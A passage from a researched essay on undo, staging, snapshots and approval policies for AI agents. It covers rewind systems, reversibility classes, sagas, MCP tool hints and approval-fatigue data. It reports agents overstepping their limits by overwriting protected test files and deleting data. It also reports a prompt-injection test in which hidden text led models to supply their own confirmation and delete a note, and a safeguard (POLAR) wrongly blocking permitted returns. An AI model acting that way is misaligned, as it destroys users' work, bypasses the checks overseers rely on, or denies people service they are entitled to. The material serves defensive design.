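One task shows where the gains come from. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and produce a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately broken test files untouched. In all three runs compared here, the agent was GPT-5.4 mini:

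- **Continuing:** The agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. It then made new broken files, but they weren't identical to the originals, and the run ended with nine of ten requirements met.
- **Restarting:** The original files came back each time, but the agent also lost its finished repairs. After 26 restarts it had met eight requirements.
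- **Rewinding:** The agent made the same mistake, returned to the moment just before it, and met all ten.

An agent that offers to "restore" a deleted file by writing it again is only offering to recreate it, and the new file can be mistaken for the original until someone compares the two.

#### Rewinding only half

In tests that removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, restoring the conversation but not the files lowered GPT-5.4's success rate to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for never rewinding. The agent's memory of the files then no longer matched the disk. Restoring the files but not the conversation gave 65.9%, and restoring both without the note gave 51.2%.

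Some products, such as CodeBuddy, let users rewind the conversation only, the code only, or both. Users sometimes want to rewind only the conversation, but the agent should then reread the files before changing them.

An important limit of the comparison is that MettleBench uses a program to notify the agent when its work is wrong. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on outside checks to detect stalled runs. Ordinary use may not include such a check, and an agent that has not identified a deletion as wrong has no reason to rewind.

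#### What stays changed

AgentRewind restores files in the workspace. It doesn't take back network requests, calls to outside services or the state of running programs. Even within the workspace there are exceptions:

- It leaves files that hold secrets, such as passwords, as they are. If the agent overwrites one, rewinding doesn't repair it.
- It doesn't restore Git history stored at the top level of the workspace, although it does restore repositories in subfolders.
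- It doesn't recreate empty folders or restore most file permissions.
- It deletes caches and build folders instead of restoring them.

Leaving files that contain secrets out of snapshots is reasonable, because every snapshot would otherwise hold another copy of each password. But the owner then needs another way to recover those files.

### Files that go back while programs keep running

A program that the agent has started can undo a restore. Suppose an agent damages a price list, and a program it started earlier loads the damaged version into memory. The harness then restores the file, but the program still has the wrong prices and writes them back over the restored file the next time it saves.

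*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring only files or only programs can leave the two mismatched. Restoring only the files leaves running programs with data in memory that is no longer on disk, while restoring only the programs leaves them working on files that have since changed. DeltaBox therefore saves files and program memory together, between one agent action and the next. On a restore, it switches the files before letting the program continue.

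Saving a program's memory used to be too slow to do after every action. Dong and colleagues found that a typical step changed about 12% of the memory and only 0.005% of the files, so DeltaBox saves just the differences. These are average times on programming tasks:

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then restart the agent and repeat its actions | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| E2B, a commercial sandbox that saves whole virtual machines | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
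| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |

DeltaBox saves checkpoints while the agent waits for the model's next answer, so the agent loses no time. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to skip checkpoints, at least in a sandbox like this one.

DeltaBox was designed for agents that try many approaches to a problem and for training models, and it deletes checkpoints that the search can no longer return to. To work as a trash for an owner who notices a mistake the next day, it would need a different rule for what to keep. It also covers only the task's own files and programs, so it can't undo a change to a database on another server.

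### Where the saved state is, and what ends it

A saved state is useful only if it outlasts the mistake. Each of these designs has its own way of losing it:

| Design | Where the earlier state is | What ends or endangers it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDev's log | In memory, with a copy in the session's folder | 50 newer operations |
| OpenDev's shadow repository | A hidden folder in the user's home folder | The weekly limit, or a command that deletes the folder |
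| Kiro's checkpoints | A shadow repository | The end of the session |
| Yan's sandbox | A copy of the workspace | A command that succeeds |
| NaSh (proposed) | A layer of old versions for each command | A commit, by the user or when the disk fills up |
| AgentRewind | A Git repository outside the workspace | A command that can reach outside the workspace |
| YoloFS | The original files, which the agent can't change | The user's commit |

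Keeping the saved state outside the project protects it from a command that clears the project folder, but not from an agent with the user's full permissions. OpenDev's shadow repository is a hidden folder that can grow large. An agent trying to free disk space might well delete it, and would then be unable to undo its earlier deletions. An ordinary .git folder is even more exposed, as the developer in the September case found.

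YoloFS gives the strongest protection against the agent. The agent's commands run entirely inside the staged view, and the operating system's kernel blocks them from committing changes or altering the rules. If the agent tried to delete the folder where YoloFS keeps its data, YoloFS would presumably just stage that deletion too.

Other designs could get some of the same benefit from ordinary permissions by running the harness under one user account and the agent's commands under another that can't write to the saved states.

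## Which agent actions can be made recoverable

Staging and snapshots protect the files an agent works on, but agents also send emails, pay bills, stop servers and change who can open a folder. A trash suits few of these actions. For some, version history can keep the old contents. For others, delayed execution can give someone time to cancel, or compensation, such as a refund, can make up for the action afterwards, but a few actions have no remedy.

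*Can You Undo It?* sets three conditions for restoring something exactly:

1. An accessible version history, or a copy made before the action, holds the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A desktop trash usually meets all three. An audit log might meet only the first, since even a full record of an agent's changes doesn't let anyone undo them.

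### Overwriting and moving

An overwritten file never enters the trash, so the right device is version history, stored where the agent can't purge it.

Moving a file is easier to reverse because only its path changes. A short log of old and new paths is enough to put thousands of files back. However, moving a file to a path already in use overwrites the file there, and the log can't restore its contents. A harness should refuse such moves or back up the existing file first. Moving a file into a folder that customers can read also publishes it, and moving it back doesn't help if they have already read it.

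### Sending, publishing and paying

"Undo send" in an email program works by holding the message for a short time after the user clicks "send", usually no more than half a minute. Clicking "undo" cancels the message before it leaves, so a mistake is recoverable only if someone notices it during the delay.

A half-minute delay before sending suits people, who often remember the missing attachment just after clicking, but an agent's owner may not look at its messages for hours. An hour's delay would catch more mistakes, but it would also hold up every correct message, whereas a trash uses storage but lets a deletion take effect immediately. An hour's delay is acceptable for a weekly summary but not for a login code. Longer delays would make sense for large mailing lists and for people the agent has never written to.

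An agent that can choose "send now" can end the delay, just as an agent with permission to purge can empty the trash. The reply to the agent should also include the message's status as waiting to be sent. Otherwise the agent may tell its user that a customer has already received the information, or see no delivery and send the message again.

Researchers disagree about whether a sent email can be compensated for. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, treat it as compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) likewise allows a cancellation message to compensate for a mistaken notification. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), however, gives a sent email as its example of an effect that cannot be compensated for.

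Both views can be right, depending on what the email contained. If an agent tells a client that Wednesday's meeting is on Tuesday, a correction on Monday repairs nearly all the damage. If it sends the client somebody else's contract, a correction may only draw attention to it. A harness that receives only the name of the tool can't distinguish these cases, so it should treat every email as the worse one.

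Publishing raises the same problem with more readers. Saving a page as a draft or scheduling its release gives someone time to stop it from being published. Once the page is public, removing it prevents new visits but leaves any copies that readers, search engines and archives have made.

Payments also suit a delay, since a payer can usually cancel a scheduled payment before it goes out. Many card payments already include a delay, because the seller first reserves the amount and collects it later. Once the money has moved, the payer depends on a refund, which may require the recipient's cooperation. Even a full refund doesn't fully restore the payer's situation if they missed a rent payment in the meantime.

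*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes making something like this standard. Outside services would either treat an agent's changes as tentative until the agent confirmed them, a pattern called try-confirm-cancel, or offer a way to compensate for them. They would also label everything done for a task with the same identifier, so they could revert it all together. Most services don't work this way, because their designers expected people to make infrequent, deliberate requests. Confirmation also adds little protection if the agent that made the mistake is the one confirming it and nothing has caused it to reconsider.

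### Access, keys and servers

Disabling accounts and keys before deleting them is the equivalent of a soft delete. A disabled account can't log in, but it keeps its identity, group memberships and links to other data. An administrator can re-enable it if a program turns out to need it. Like the waiting period for encryption keys at AWS, the disabled period also reveals hidden dependencies, if it is long enough to include rare jobs such as a month-end payroll run.

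Disabling an account is recoverable only if somebody can still re-enable it. If an agent disables its own administrator account, the action may fail the second condition for an exact restore, even though nothing has been lost. Some services let a user revoke a token but not disable it. Recovery then means issuing a new token and updating every program that used the old one, which is compensation.

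An agent's change to access rights can be reversed if the old rules were saved, but restoring them doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. A colleague who wrongly lost access may have been unable to work for an afternoon, and someone who wrongly gained it may have read material they shouldn't have seen. An automatic expiry date on new access limits how long a wrongly granted permission lasts, even if nobody notices the mistake.

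Stopping a server is much safer than deleting it, because the disks normally survive and someone can restart it. Programs may still lose whatever they held only in memory, and some cloud servers have temporary disks that lose their contents when the server stops. A snapshot that includes memory helps with this, but it can't recover orders lost while the server was down.

### Five classes and 536 tools

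Waghmare and Sufi sort such actions into five Reversibility Classes, each with a suggested rule for agents:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The three conditions above | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable result at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
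| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without explicit authorization |

The worst effect of an action determines its class, and an unrecognized action counts as R4. Changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects are R3. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

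A saved copy can lower an action's class, unless the action is a disclosure. For example, an edit to a private file drops to R1 if the harness confirms before the edit that it has saved the old version. If the save fails, the original class applies.

The classes describe recovery, not the severity of the harm. A wrong payment of €50,000 might be compensable and still bankrupt a small company before the refund arrives.

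Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI models:

| Class | Share of tools | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (R0) | 62.1% | 333 |
| Restorable (R1) | 5.8% | 31 |
| Compensable (R2) | 3.4% | 18 |
| Hard to recover (R3) | 7.3% | 39 |
| Irreversible (R4) | 21.5% | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 15% are restorable and 57% are irreversible. These labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and each tool counts once, however often agents use it.

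Actual use looks much less alarming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API and found that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. This doesn't conflict with the earlier figure, because an agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and sampling by call gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps. Claude classified the calls and couldn't always tell a real action from a test. The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, so the share may have changed as agents have taken on other work.

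#### A review that matched half the labels

To check the labels, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. 75 ratings matched the draft label, 67 were higher (harder to recover) and six were lower. This was a weak test of whether two people would agree, because Sufi is one of the study's two authors and made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI's proposals in batches. At least one of the AI's proposals was wrong because it didn't account for a search tool's ability to write to a file.

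The match rate of 51% therefore isn't an estimate of accuracy. Neither set of ratings is known to be correct, and a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong. It also doesn't show that the five classes are useless. The breakdown is more informative:

| Draft label | Tools rated | Same rating in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

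The ratings matched in 58 of 68 cases at the two ends of the scale, but in only 17 of 80 cases in between. The review included every tool labelled restorable, and only one kept that label. Fifteen moved to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible.

According to Waghmare and Sufi, the differences partly reflect assumptions about whether outsiders might see the change, who can carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. A tool's name and description don't establish any of these. Creating a calendar entry, for example, may be restorable in a private calendar but not in one that notifies 200 guests. The label "restorable" therefore has to apply to a tool in a particular set-up, and someone has to check that set-up before an agent acts on the label. Until then, the higher of two conflicting ratings is the safer choice, because R1 is the only class in which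 an agent may change things without asking first or having a budget.

### Looking for an inverse

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes, based on what happens when one action follows another. An action is reversible if a second action, its inverse, cancels it exactly. For example, deleting a file cancels creating it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable result, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or compensation would cost too much, as with a settled payment.

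The fourth class, "idempotent", covers actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. But its formula requires only that doing an action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file also meets that requirement, because the second attempt finds nothing to delete. Implementations should therefore use the verbal definition instead of the formula.

The definition of an inverse also applies only if nobody changes anything between the action and its reversal. If a colleague had added to the new file, deleting it would also delete those additions, as with dropping the agent's table in SQLite.

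It follows almost directly from these definitions that once an agent has taken a compensable action its user no longer wants, even the best planner can't avoid having to compensate for it. If the unwanted action is irreversible, nothing can fully satisfy the user. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but making the remaining ones easier to undo requires changing the tools or postponing the irreversible steps.

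Zhai and colleagues tested a way to limit the damage when users change their minds during a task. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it, compensates where possible and continues. On simulated event, travel and publishing tasks, it discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for undoing everything and starting again. A model rated the quality of the results at 3.07 out of 5 for their method and 3.17 for starting again, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Both scored below agents that knew the final request from the start, which got 3.79.

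Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for a way back before each action. Their system works like this:

1. A person writes down in advance which tools reverse or compensate for which others, and under what conditions.
2. When the agent proposes a change, the system searches these relations for a sequence of actions that would undo it, given the current state of the database.
3. It scores each step of that sequence from 0 to 1. An exact inverse can score 1, compensation scores less if it loses more, and irreversible or external effects score 0.
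4. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the system blocks the agent's action if that score is below 0.80.

The airline tools show why a written list of opposites isn't enough. Rebooking after a cancellation creates a new reservation number, so POLAR counts it as compensation, not as an inverse. In real life, the old seat and price may also be gone, so a mistaken cancellation can be harder to repair than a mistaken booking.

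Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the retail tasks, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because it classed them as external effects, even though the customer may well have asked for them.

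Even the airline gains may come entirely from refusing to act rather than from finding inverses. In a separate test with one model, the researchers let the system accept only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so the system blocked nearly every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and the system never runs the recoveries it finds to check that they work.

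### Sagas and a cancelled trip

Many tasks involve actions at several companies, and no single database can roll them all back. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a technique for long database transactions that programmers now also use across separate services. A saga splits the work into steps and pairs each one with a compensating step. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for those already completed, normally in reverse order.

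Suppose an agent arranges a conference trip for Lena:

| Step | Compensating step | What Lena loses |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a €300 flight | Cancel it | A €60 fee |
| Book a hotel room | Cancel it before the deadline | Nothing |
| Buy a €150 conference ticket | None, as it is non-refundable | €150 |
| Email her host the arrival time | Send a correction | Some of the host's time |

If the conference is sold out, the third step fails. The saga cancels the hotel and then the flight, and Lena loses €60. If all four steps succeed and she has to cancel a week later, she loses €210. Cancelling doesn't fully undo the bookings, but in both cases it is much better than paying for a trip she can't take.

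If the agent had bought the ticket first and then found no flight, Lena would have lost €150. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* advises designers to leave irreversible steps until all critical checks have succeeded. Buying the ticket is what Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls a pivot, the point of no return. The system should be able to retry any later steps safely until they work.

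Automatic cancellation can also be the wrong response. In Microsoft's travel example, a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Offering another hotel is better than cancelling the flights, and the customer should decide.

Compensation can also fail. If the airline's website is down, the saga has to record how far it got and try again later, and a repeated cancellation mustn't charge the fee twice. Meanwhile, other people can see and act on the bookings. The hotel may turn away another guest, or a colleague's agent may hire a car to share with Lena from the airport. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents act at once, undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others.

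A more basic problem is that the classic saga starts compensating only when a step fails. If the agent books the wrong week, every step succeeds, so compensation never starts. To undo the booking, somebody has to notice the mistake, and the system must have kept its list of compensating steps after the task ended. The hotel's cancellation deadline then acts as the retention window, so the hotel decides how long it lasts.

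Agents make sagas harder to write because programmers normally pair each step with a compensating action in advance, while an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for prompting a model to do parts of this work, because the model can hallucinate. It seems safer to attach a tested compensating action to each tool. In the *Five-Plane* design, permission to act would also include permission to compensate, so an agent allowed to book a flight could cancel it without a new approval. Actions with no compensation would need explicit authorization.

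Ding and colleagues propose linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If Lena's calendar had the wrong date, her assistant could use those links to find every booking that depended on that date.

### Choosing a device for each action

When a user rolls back a task, the system in *Task-State Governance* marks which steps it can and can't restore, so that the user doesn't assume everything is reversible. An ordinary trash or undo button gives no such warning. The last column of the table below lists what the owner may wrongly believe is safe.

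| Action | Most suitable device | Where a trash or undo button gives false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Soft delete | A command may bypass the trash |
| Overwriting a file | Version history | The old contents never enter the trash |
| Moving a file | Log of old locations | Moving it back doesn't restore a file it replaced |
| Sending a message | Delay, then a correction if one would help | Deleting the sender's copy leaves the recipient's |
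| Paying | Delay, then a refund | Deleting the payment record doesn't return the money |
| Granting access | Expiry date and a saved access list | Removing access doesn't take back what someone has read |
| Removing access | Saved access list | Restoring access doesn't make up for missed work |
| Revoking a credential | Disable first and delete later, or issue a replacement | Restoring a leaked key also restores a thief's access |
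| Stopping a server | Restart, with a snapshot taken beforehand | The disks return, but unsaved memory and missed orders don't |
| Publishing | Draft or scheduled release, and no reliable device afterwards | Moving the page to the trash leaves other people's copies |

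## How defaults change recovery from mistakes

A harness can ask the user before an agent does something risky, or it can let the agent act and keep a way to undo it. An undo is no help with an action that nobody can reverse, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. For most other actions a designer has a choice, which determines what users have to pay attention to:

| | Ask first | Allow with an undo |
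|---|---|---|
| What the user judges | A proposed command | Its result |
| When it takes attention | At every request | After a mistake, or at a review |
| How it usually fails | The user approves without reading | Nobody notices until the old data is gone |

### Undo instead of warnings

Designers debated this choice long before AI agents existed. In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart, the interface designer Aza Raskin argues that people who have clicked "OK" many times in answer to the same question will click it out of habit, even when they don't mean to. Closing a window and dismissing its warning become a single action. Raskin thinks a louder warning makes this worse, because people hurry to get rid of it.

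Raskin also considers warnings that nobody can dismiss by habit. The game Guild Wars makes players type a character's name before deleting it. He objects that players then concentrate on the typing rather than on whether they want to lose the character. He would drop the warning and provide an undo, so that people can close their work "with reckless abandon". His model is Gmail, which deletes a message immediately, shows an undo link, and keeps the message in the trash for anyone who misses the link.

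According to Salon (2000), his father, Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, had made the same point about questions like "Do you really want to empty your trash?" Platt says in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* that he has never seen anyone respond to such a question by clicking "No" in relief.

These arguments mostly concern unintended actions, which psychologists call slips. Someone who deletes the wrong message usually notices within seconds, so even a short undo window is enough. The argument about habit applies fully to agents, because a person still has to answer the questions. But an agent's owner may take far longer to notice a mistake, so the argument for a quick undo link doesn't fully apply.

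One reader of Raskin's essay described a phone that deleted a contact without a warning or an undo, and concluded that a warning is better than nothing. Many agents' tools also delete things without a warning or a way to undo it.

### How often people stop an agent

Claude Code originally asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests.

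Approving 97% of requests is correct if 97% of them are harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out how people respond to a harmful request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with Raskin's argument.

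The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own files. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what. Anthropic published the study to support a product change. Real owners might do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better before anyone could rely on their approval.

Many users override the default of asking for permission. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Since Claude Code's checkpoints don't cover shell commands, these users may have no approval step and no way to undo the deletion when the agent runs `rm`.

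In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the questions with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) blocks those it considers dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. The published counts also show how little the two kinds of review would add to each other:

| Who stopped the command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 |
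| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Asking the testers as well would have stopped six more commands. Only an undo or a backup could have helped with the 110 that passed both checks.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of this gap.

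Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of them probably just want a different plan, but the figure suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional question about the whole task than to a stream of questions about commands.

### How strongly defaults hold

The Claude Code figures are a little surprising, because research on defaults generally finds that people keep them. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants in total. Each dataset compared an opt-in choice, such as ticking a box to become an organ donor, with an opt-out version.

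The average effect was d = 0.68, meaning the two groups differed by about two thirds of a standard deviation. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. But results varied widely, and of the 58 effects, 46 were clearly positive, ten were inconclusive, and two were negative.

Later criticism concerns "nudges" in general, which are changes to how a choice is presented and include defaults. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a larger collection of nudge studies in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. When they corrected for publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

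The title overstates what this means for defaults. Defaults count as "structure" nudges, for which the corrected estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the analysis was inconclusive about whether an effect exists. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own collection of studies for bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

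Other critics reject the use of averages. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that both the original and the corrected figures are meaningless because they combine results that aren't comparable. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average doesn't give the effect of any specific intervention, and Szaszi, Higney and colleagues take a similar view in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022). A later meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimates the effect of defaults separately at 0.58, but from only 14 results and with a range from 0.17 to 1.00.

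Defaults therefore often matter, but nobody can apply a figure from one setting to another. Their effect can also shrink over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) found that automatic enrolment raises retirement savings less in the long run than early results suggested. Employees change jobs and withdraw much of the money, and many opt out of automatic increases in their savings rate.

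#### From pension savers to engineers

An engineer configuring a tool usually knows more about the options than an employee joining a pension plan, and may be choosing for a whole company. Employees can also easily ignore a bad pension default for years, whereas a default that asks permission interrupts users many times a day, which probably explains why so many Claude Code users have changed it. An undo default doesn't interrupt users, so they have less reason to turn it off, although storage costs can give them one.

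Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults work better when people take them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. An engineer could well see a vendor's settings as both. But much of a software default's effect doesn't depend on how people see it. When Railway gave its API a 48-hour window, existing scripts that called volumeDelete got the window without anyone making a decision. The 27-point average doesn't measure this kind of effect, where the default applies to every caller that doesn't specify otherwise.

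Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that about 17% of users enable the read-only mode in GitHub's tools, which is off by default. Some of the others need their agents to write, so the mode wouldn't suit them. But a safeguard that people have to turn on will still leave many of them unprotected.

### What a tool declares about itself

A harness could ask fewer questions if it knew which actions were recoverable. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's developer attach four hints. Each is true or false, and the standard makes a cautious assumption when one is missing:

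| Hint | What it tells the harness | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves everything unchanged | It may change things |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes may destroy something or only add to it | It may destroy something |
| idempotentHint | Whether repeating the same call is safe | Repeating it may not be safe |
| openWorldHint | Whether it deals with outside people or systems | It does |

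A harness must not rely on the hints unless they come from a trusted server (the program that supplies the tools), because a malicious server can label a deletion tool as read-only.

Even accurate hints don't cover restoration. Suppose one tool moves a file to a 30-day trash and another deletes it permanently. Their developers could reasonably give them identical hints, because both tools change data and remove something. If the first developer instead marks the tool as non-destructive because the file is recoverable, the harness can't distinguish it from a tool that only adds files. No hint specifies how long the old copy is kept, where it is or which account may restore it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, likewise found no hint for compensation or staging.

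Many tools have no hints at all. Trofimov and Novikov collected the declarations of 98,291 tools and found at least one hint on 74%, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of the tools. Without that publisher, the share was 53%. Only 3.1% of all the tools were declared destructive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in its sample. On each server, either all of the tools had hints or none did.

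#### When neither side asks

The cautious assumptions have no effect if the harness ignores them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and toolkits that run agents. By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary tool call, and only one, Codex CLI, used the hints to decide when to ask for approval. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server side either.

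A server can send the user a question through the harness only if the harness supports this. One database server requests confirmation before dropping a database, but drops it without confirmation if the harness can't pass on the request. Of 168 destructive tools that request confirmation by default, 130 can run without a person's answer when the harness can't pass on the request. Thirty of these proceed without confirmation, and the other 100 accept a confirmation that the model can supply.

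Yao and colleagues tested this second arrangement by having the agent read text that contained a hidden instruction to delete a note. Even when the instruction didn't mention the confirmation setting, models that attempted the deletion set it themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts. A confirmation like this delays an agent by at most one call.

They then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without anyone's approval. If every application asked the user before running any tool not marked as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. But users would also have to answer a question in 82.6% of harmless pairs, up from 32.5%, which would probably make approval fatigue much worse.

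#### Hints compared with recovery classes

Waghmare and Sufi converted MCP hints into their five reversibility classes, described in the previous section. A read-only tool became R0 (no effect), and any other tool that deals with outsiders became R4 (irreversible). The remaining tools became R1 (restorable) or R3 (hard to recover), depending on the destructive hint. No combination of hints could produce R2 (can be compensated for).

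*Can You Undo It?* could compare the class given by the hints with the draft label for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, with the hints giving a higher class for 85 and a lower class for 33. If a harness asked for approval at R2 and above, using the hints instead of the labels would change its behaviour for 61 tools. For 20 of these, the hints would let the agent act where the label required approval.

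Sufi's own review matched only about half of the draft labels it checked, so the labels aren't a reliable standard and the comparison doesn't show that the hints were wrong 118 times. But the hints do lack an R2 class, so a harness that reads only the hints can't tell that a booking is refundable.

### A replay of 2,158 runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether users would face fewer questions if a harness asked only about actions that are hard to undo. They applied several policies to the recorded calls from 2,158 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks, and counted the approval points, the calls where a policy would have stopped to ask. Of these runs, 1,209 were benign, meaning nobody had planted an attack. Among the rest, they identified 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action.

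| Policy | Approval points in benign runs | Attack actions it would ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask about every change | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Use the reversibility classes and track what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| The same, with saved copies | 1,903 | 29 of 29 |

The classes led to nine more questions than the much simpler rule of asking about every change. They also caught more attacks, but only because visits to web pages counted as a possible way to leak data. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the policy caught 18 attacks, the same number as the simpler rule.

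Saving the old state removed only one approval point from the benign runs because few actions qualified. The simulation allowed it only for additions to private files. Only 15 of the 59 recorded additions to files met that condition, and 14 of those were in runs with a planted attack. All 15 saved copies restored correctly.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of this. Simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company accounted for 1,819 of the 1,904 approval points, and restoring a file does little to reverse a cancelled booking. Most of a coding agent's actions change files, and YoloFS needed no interruptions inside the project folder. The replay is therefore weak evidence about coding agents, but it suggests that an undo for files won't greatly reduce the number of approvals people must give an agent that handles bookings and refunds.

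The agents never ran under any of these policies, so the replay can't show whether users would have approved the right actions or whether an agent would have behaved differently after a refusal.

### Does an undo make people careless?

People who know they can undo a mistake may take less care to avoid one. Economists call this risk compensation, and the best-known research on it concerns driving. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules hadn't reduced road deaths, because drivers responded by taking more risks. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing seat belts did reduce deaths, with no significant sign that drivers compensated.

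Neither result transfers easily to software. A driver with a seat belt still has strong reasons to avoid a crash, while someone with an easy and reliable undo has little reason to avoid a wrong deletion. Undo is partly meant to allow carelessness, as Raskin's "reckless abandon" implies, because checking everything twice takes time. One of his readers replied that people can also make caution a habit. Results from the 1,053 testers suggest that permission requests are a poor way to maintain that habit.

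None of the experiments on agents discussed so far directly tested whether agents become careless when deletions can be undone. The closest evidence is from the YoloFS experiment, in which Claude Code went ahead with the damaging command in all 11 tasks with the filesystem and in ten without it. A difference of one task is too small to support a conclusion. A proper test would give the same agent the same tasks, tell it in half the runs that deletions go to a trash, and compare the number of wrong deletions.

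The result would affect how much designers should tell an agent. A reply that mentions the retention window can stop the agent from trying a more forceful command, but it might also make the agent more likely to delete things. If so, a designer could keep the undo feature without telling the agent.

An undo option could also lead to more mistakes because people delegate more work to agents. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although auto mode isn't an undo option and those customers may have been busier to begin with. If an agent does 25% more work at the same error rate, it makes 25% more mistakes.

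### How many more mistakes an undo can absorb

An undo can reduce losses even if it makes mistakes more common. Suppose that each action has a probability *p* of being a mistake, and that an unrepaired mistake costs *L*. If asking first catches a share *q* of mistakes, the expected loss per action is:

loss with asking = p × (1 − q) × L

With an undo, the owner recovers a share *r* of mistakes in time, at a cost of *c* each. Suppose that carelessness multiplies the number of mistakes by *k*:

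loss with an undo = k × p × [(1 − r) × L + r × c]

The undo gives the lower loss if:

k < (1 − q) ÷ [(1 − r) + r × c/L]

This leaves out storage costs and the time users spend answering questions. The table shows the largest *k* for which the undo does at least as well, if recovery incurs 5% of the full loss. The testers' rate is 13.6%, and the classifier's is 89%.

| Share recovered in time | Compared with no check | Compared with a check that catches 13.6% | Compared with a check that catches 89% |
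|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16.8 | 14.5 | 1.8 |
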